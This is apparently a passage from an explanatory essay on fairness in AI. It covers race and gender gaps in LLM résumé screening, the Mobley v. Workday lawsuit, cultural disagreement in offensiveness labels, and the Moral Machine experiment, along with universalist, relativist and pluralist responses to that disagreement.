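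### An error of adjustment or a chosen value

Suppose a model screens identical résumés and calls back 51% of applicants with Black names and 50% of those with white names. The developer may have wanted equal treatment and overshot, which is an error by its own standards. It may have wanted to make up for discrimination by other employers, so the gap reflects a value. Or it may never have thought about hiring, and the gap is a side effect of training the model to be respectful in conversation. The model's decisions would be the same in each case, so auditing more of them cannot show which explanation is right, just as a longer hiring record could not reveal a recruiter's motives.

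Wang and colleagues found that adjusted models gave women and Black candidates more credit for the same skills. Statistical discrimination in these groups' favor could also explain this, without overshooting or a preference. A human employer might give the extra credit because they believe that someone who reached the same level despite more obstacles must be more capable. Whether that belief is accurate is a factual question, but studies with invented candidates can't answer it, because the candidates never start work.

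The models penalize disabled people, older people and speakers of African American English, which counts against a deliberate policy of helping disadvantaged groups. A side effect, or a correction aimed at the most visible signals, seems more likely. This evidence is only suggestive, because a developer might care about race and gender and give little thought to age.

Better evidence of intent would come from inside the company: the instructions it gave to the people who rated answers, the examples it wrote about hiring, and the target it set when it tested for gaps before release. The gap is an error if the target was zero and the model missed it, but the company's choice if the target was above zero. The company's response after an outsider reports the gap would also be informative, as the employers' response was when they learned the true scores on the maths quiz.

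A published policy can help determine whether a gap is an error if the policy is specific. A promise that changing only a candidate's name will never change a decision would make any name gap an error by the developer's stated standard. A general commitment to fairness would not, because it could mean identical treatment or extra help. A policy also doesn't prove what a company trained its model to do. Samuel Marks, one of the two researchers who treat the gaps as a fault to remove, works at Anthropic, which develops Claude, but a research paper isn't company policy.

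Olmo 3 is unusual because its developer has released its training data. Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 safety examples from that data. About 5.8% mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability, but examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. This fits the idea that models learned to favor the groups whose equality the examples defended most often. The examples argued for equality rather than preference, so if they caused the gap between groups, the developer probably didn't intend it. With only three groups to compare, the link could be a coincidence. A direct test would be to retrain the model without those examples and check whether the gap disappears.

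The developer's intent may matter less to an employer than the employer's own instructions. The employers in Karvonen and Marks's prompts had told the model to ignore race and gender, so the gap was an error for them even if the developer had wanted it. The legal ban on treating applicants differently by race also generally applies whichever race is favored. But repeating the instruction may not remove the gap. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and found that five models together rated women 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard gender made no meaningful difference, but deleting the name removed nearly all of the gap.

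Deleting names would not have been enough in the American experiments, because models also responded to membership of a historically Black college's alumni network. Karvonen and Marks instead found the direction in which a model's internal values shift when a candidate's apparent race or gender changes, and fixed the value along that direction at the midpoint between the groups. This usually cut the gaps to under one point. The method assumes that two people with the same résumé should have the same chance. Someone who thinks the same résumé is a greater achievement for one of them would call the original gap fairer.

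### Mobley v. Workday

In the main American lawsuit over such tools, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers using its screening tools had rejected him, by his account, 80 to 100 times. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let others proceed. The remaining claims mainly allege disparate impact by race, sex, age and disability, which does not require proof of intent. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the plaintiffs blame tools that rely on historical hiring data, which is the older problem of copying a biased record. Workday replies that its customers make the hiring decisions, that its technology considers only job qualifications, and that it tests its products for bias. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday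 AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to let them sue on behalf of a class of rejected applicants. Workday opposed this in November, arguing that no common evidence could show that it made decisions for all its customers, and asked the judge to break up a provisional group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to a Reuters report carried by Boursorama, Lin will hear arguments on the class in March 2027.

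## Moral judgments that differ by culture

The ratings that developers use to adjust a language model come from people who often disagree with one another. So do the labels that train filters for offensive posts. Developers usually ask several people about each item and pool the answers into one label, by taking an average or a majority vote. A simple model of a single answer is

rating = shared value of the item + term for the rater's culture + random variation

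The shared value is what all raters respond to in the item. The cultural term is how much stricter or more lenient people from the rater's region are about it, and the random part covers moods, slips and misreadings. A developer who keeps only the pooled label discards the cultural term along with the random part, although a consistent difference between regions is more informative than a slip.

### What a majority label hides

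Suppose a developer asks 70 raters from one region and 30 from another whether two comments are offensive.

| | Region 1 (70 raters) | Region 2 (30 raters) | All raters | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | 14 say offensive | 26 say offensive | 40 of 100 | Not offensive |
| Second comment | 28 say offensive | 12 say offensive | 40 of 100 | Not offensive |

The first comment offends 20% of raters in region 1 and 87% in region 2, while the second offends 40% in each region. Yet the two comments have the same vote count and therefore the same label, and recruiting more raters in the same proportions would not reveal the difference. If the developer had instead recruited 30 people from region 1 and 70 from region 2, about 67 of the 100 would have objected to the first comment, and its label would have been "offensive". The second comment's label would have stayed the same.

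Averaging scores has a similar effect. The random parts cancel out, but the cultural terms remain in the label as an average, with region 1 given 70% of the weight. The label no longer shows that the regions differed. If they disagree in the same direction about thousands of comments, a system trained on the labels will learn mostly region 1's standard and apply it in region 2.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

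*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) measured how much cultural regions differ in what they find offensive. Its 4,309 participants came from 21 countries in eight regions, and each rated about 40 social media comments on a five-point scale of offensiveness. At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

Average offensiveness ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Raters in Arab countries and Latin America found the comments most offensive, while those in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) found them least offensive. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for raters' age, gender or social status. They also remained, though somewhat smaller, among the half of participants who received a definition of extremely offensive language, so different understandings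 of the word "offensive" do not fully explain them.

But differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. A rater's region is therefore a weak guide to their judgment, and real regions are seldom as divided as the two in the example. On a questionnaire about moral values, participants who scored a point above their country's average on care, the concern to avoid hurting others, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The country's average care score had no significant effect.

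Regions can still split over particular comments. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) analyzed the same participants' ratings and found that regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, a sexual orientation or transgender people. Regions disagreed less about comments the researchers had chosen because earlier raters were split over them. One comment complained about transgender athletes and students and blamed feminism. Most raters in Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania called it offensive, and most in the other four regions did not. A developer who recruited raters in Western Europe would have recorded the opposite label from one who recruited in North America. Some such reversals are probably due to chance, because with as few as three raters per region, one person can change a region's majority.

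### Keeping disagreement in the data

More recently, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of a chatbot's answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then used them to train several models. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. Training on every rating reduced the models' toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on majority votes did.

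However, averaging the ratings worked nearly as well, even though an average also hides who disagreed. The benefit may therefore come from the finer detail that a majority vote discards rather than from preserving minority views. Someone also had to decide that less toxicity meant success and whose standard of toxicity to use, which matters because men in the study rated answers 18% less toxic than women did.

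Keeping individual ratings achieves little if the system pools them later. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that three people each labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained one model on the majority labels, another on the proportion of votes for each label, and a third to predict the labels of 106 individual raters. All three were right about 80% of the time on posts where the raters had agreed, but only 55 to 58% of the time on the rest. The third model did worst on the disputed posts. It averaged its predictions for individual raters at the end, which the researchers acknowledge can erase minority views it had learned.

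That model did have one advantage, which was lower confidence when it was wrong about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Its confidence in those cases averaged 50%, compared with 71% for the model trained on majority labels. A platform could send posts to a human moderator when the model's confidence is low.

Muhumuza and his co-authors also checked whether the disagreement was just carelessness. Raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, at least half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. These raters seem to have read the post in the same way but applied different standards. The dataset doesn't record where they came from, so nobody can tell whether their standards differed because of culture or personal judgment.

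Pooling can have larger effects once a language model learns from the labels. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes "preference collapse", in which strong optimization concentrates a model's answers on the few that score best and amplifies the majority's views. If raters split 60–40, the model can end up giving the majority's answer nearly every time, much as a small average difference between recommended films became a fixed order in a ranking.

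Finished models also seem to favor some cultures' values. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' advice on personal dilemmas in ten countries with how people in those countries answered the World Values Survey. The advice was more individualist than the survey answers overall, especially for Nigeria, but for Japan it was more traditional.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that Chinese models and a model adapted to Arabic also gave answers close to Western ones on a common test of cultural values. This casts doubt on the obvious explanation for such answers, which is that the models learned from mostly Western text. The paper suggests that the test may be at fault, since it consists of ten survey questions in English that researchers designed for people. A developer who adjusted a model based on this test might be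 responding to a measurement error.

### Who is judged and who is judging

The raters' labels are structured much like the selectors' grades at St George's, where individual quirks averaged out but a shared deduction remained. In both cases, someone has to decide whether a system should learn the consistent pattern. Researchers who study hiring usually call the pattern bias and try to remove it, while those who study labels increasingly call it a perspective and try to keep it. Preserving every consistent pattern would have kept the deduction at St George's.

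The cultural term differs from a recruiter's prejudice because it depends on the person judging rather than the person being judged. If a recruiter takes five points off every applicant from group B, those applicants lose out to equally good applicants from group A. If raters in one region score every comment a point higher, they don't treat any writer or target worse than another. They are applying a stricter standard that they would also live under themselves.

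This is a good reason to tolerate some differences between regions, but it doesn't justify removing every pattern of the first kind and keeping every pattern of the second. A standard that depends only on the judge can also be unfair. Bail defendants assigned to a strict judge could go to jail while similar defendants went home. Regional standards raise the same problem when a company trains a filter on one region's ratings and uses it everywhere.

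A more serious difficulty is that a pattern can depend on both the judge and the judged. Suppose two regions rate equally harsh insults on a scale from 0 to 4:

| | Insult to Christians | Insult to gay people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Region 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The two regions are equally strict overall and differ only in whom they protect, so a developer who preserves region 2's view as a cultural perspective also preserves its lower concern for gay people. The recruiter's five-point penalty likewise depends on both the applicant's group and the person judging, since another recruiter might not apply it. If most people in her country shared her prejudice, the same penalty would be a cultural difference. The *D3CODE* findings suggest that such mixed patterns are not rare, because comments about social groups divided regions most.

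A pattern can depend on who is judged without being a prejudice. The same insult may be more frightening to people whose places of worship have been attacked, and a rater who scores it higher for that reason is responding to a difference in harm. Separating patterns that depend on who judges from those that depend on who is judged can help a developer find the ones that need a justification. To decide which to keep, the developer also needs a view about which differences between people matter.

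Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that raters from the communities a post targets help label it. They cite earlier research arguing that a majority vote may be systematically wrong when those people are a minority of the raters. But reading insults against one's own community all day is harmful, so they want the work to be voluntary and properly paid, with mental-health support. Someone must also decide who can speak for a community whose members disagree.

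### The Moral Machine

The largest study of moral judgments across cultures asked people to choose between demographic groups. The Moral Machine website showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of lives at stake, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and the characters' age, sex, fitness and social status.

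Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. With everything else averaged out, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Visitors had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, fit people over unfit ones, and executives over homeless people.

The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America and some places with French influence. Preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, which also had a particularly strong preference for sparing women. The participants volunteered and may not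 be typical of their countries, but the clusters broadly match those in earlier research on culture.

A developer could not use these data to both remove prejudice and keep cultural differences. Keeping the differences would make cars give more weight to a pedestrian's social status in Southern countries than in Eastern ones, while removing the preferences between groups would mean overruling people in all three clusters.

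It is also unclear whether these preferences are values. People in countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for saving higher-status characters. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may influence people's moral preferences. Alternatively, people who accept inequality may both tolerate it in their economy and favor higher-status characters on the website. Under the first explanation, the preference looks more like a habit that people might reject if they noticed it.

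### A rule against weighing personal features

The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) proposed 20 rules for automated vehicles, and the ninth conflicts with the results that Awad and colleagues later published. It prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It doesn't mention social status, but it gives these features as examples of what a car must ignore. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

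The German government included a similar requirement in its 2021 bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). If a vehicle cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, its accident-avoidance system must not weight those lives by personal characteristics. The law came into force that July.

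Awad and colleagues warn that a rule of equal treatment will be hard to defend when a car sacrifices children. But many people may support such a rule when a survey offers it as an option. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, point out that the Moral Machine made visitors choose between groups, with no option to treat them equally. In their own study of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, 87.7% of those who had to choose between men and women saved the women. Among those who were also offered equal treatment, 97.9% chose it. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

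In a reply published with this criticism, Awad and colleagues objected that the options favoring one group said whom the car would kill, while the equality option did not mention killing. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell on several questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status.

The reply also included new data from 585,531 visitors, who adjusted sliders after finishing the dilemmas to show how much each factor ought to matter. They could put a slider in the middle to treat both sides equally. Most still favored the young. For social status, however, visitors usually chose equality, although their earlier decisions had favored people of higher status. Awad and colleagues suggest that these visitors had an implicit bias and would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

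Judged by what people endorse, the preference for high status looks more like an error, and the preference for the young looks more like a value. This evidence is worldwide and doesn't show whether the sliders would have changed the differences between regions. It does show that two regions may choose differently even if they have the same values.

### Adding up the votes

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), one of the Moral Machine experiment's authors described its original purpose as purely descriptive, yet he and two of his co-authors helped write a proposal for using the results to make decisions. That proposal, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), estimates the preferences of 1.3 million visitors to the experiment's website from 18 million of their choices, and combines them into a rule that can choose between outcomes in real time.

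*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) criticizes averaging voters' preferences to decide whom a self-driving car should save. The car would multiply each feature of an outcome by the average weight voters give it, add up the results, and pick the outcome with the higher total. Suppose ten of 100 voters give high social status a weight of 1, and the other 90 give it 0 because they believe it should never count. The average weight is 0.1, so whenever two pedestrians are otherwise alike, the car will save the one with higher status, as the ten voters want. The method treats the other 90 as if they had no opinion about status, when in fact they object to counting it.

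*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each of 137 countries in the Moral Machine data as one voter. This stops countries with many respondents from outvoting those with few. But it also gives each person in a small country more influence than each person in a large one, and it drops minority views within each country before the vote.

Respondents' votes also can't settle which features a survey should include. The Moral Machine's designers included sex, age and status but not race, so they excluded one kind of preference before collecting any responses. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) calls leaving out racial and ethnic bias bad anthropology, because such bias is widespread. If the designers had included race, they might well have found racial preferences in many countries, and hardly anyone would want a car to follow them.

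### Universalist, relativist and pluralist answers

Universalists hold that some moral principles apply everywhere, whatever people there believe. On this view, the German commission's rule would be right in Brazil and Japan too, and a culture's preference for sparing high-status people would be a moral mistake even if everyone in that culture endorsed it. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* similarly objects that the Moral Machine adds up cultural preferences without evaluating them ethically.

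Universalists have to explain how anyone knows which principles are universal. The German commission had 14 members, including two car-company executives and a bishop, and their agreement can't show that their rule binds people elsewhere. Popular agreement would favor a different rule, because the preference for sparing the young is much more widespread than the commission's view of age. A universalist can consistently answer that truth doesn't depend on votes, but then the rule needs an argument that someone from another culture would have reason to accept. Without one, it may be only a local custom that its authors can impose.

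Relativists hold that a moral judgment is right or wrong only by the standards of a particular culture. They would train each region's filter on that region's ratings and let cars there follow local preferences. This would prevent Western companies from imposing their standards on everybody else. The offensiveness studies don't establish relativism, though, because people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. Davani and colleagues say in *D3CODE* that they don't regard any culture's labels as more correct, but also that their results should not determine platforms' policies.

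The relativist's greatest difficulty is with people whom their own culture treats badly. If most people in a region think insults to gay people are harmless, a filter that follows the region's standard will leave gay people there unprotected, though they too belong to the culture. Relativists have to decide whose standard counts as the culture's, and they usually choose the majority's. Majority voting, which hid region 2's judgments in the first example, would then hide the judgments of minorities within each region. Since individuals differ much more than regions do, this could exclude the judgments of a great many people. Davani and colleagues themselves warn that defining harm by a culture's values can conflict with fairness to marginalized groups within it.

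Pluralists take a position between the two. Ali and colleagues, who trace value pluralism to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, describe it as the view that several conflicting values can each be valid, with no universal order of importance. One culture may give more weight to free speech and another to protection from insult, and neither is necessarily mistaken. A pluralist can still say that some judgments are unreasonable.

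*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model could respond to disagreement. It could present several reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective when a user asks for it, or give different answers about as often as people in a population do. The paper adds that developers should say whose judgments define success. For decisions that allow only one result, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) suggests following courts, which issue a binding judgment by majority and publish the dissenting opinions. A content filter could similarly remove a post and record that a third of raters would have kept it. This approach would be less useful for self-driving cars, because a record of disagreement would do little for someone a car had hit.

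Critics can ask pluralists where the reasonable range ends. Suppose a pluralist lets regions differ about age but not about social status. She might argue that everybody is young before they are old, so a rule that favors the young can benefit each person at some point, whereas a rule that favors the rich leaves many people worse off all their lives. That seems a good reason to treat the two differently, but it relies on a universal principle of fairness, which she must apply even to regions that reject it. She still needs some universal principles, though fewer than the German commission did, since she can leave age to each region.
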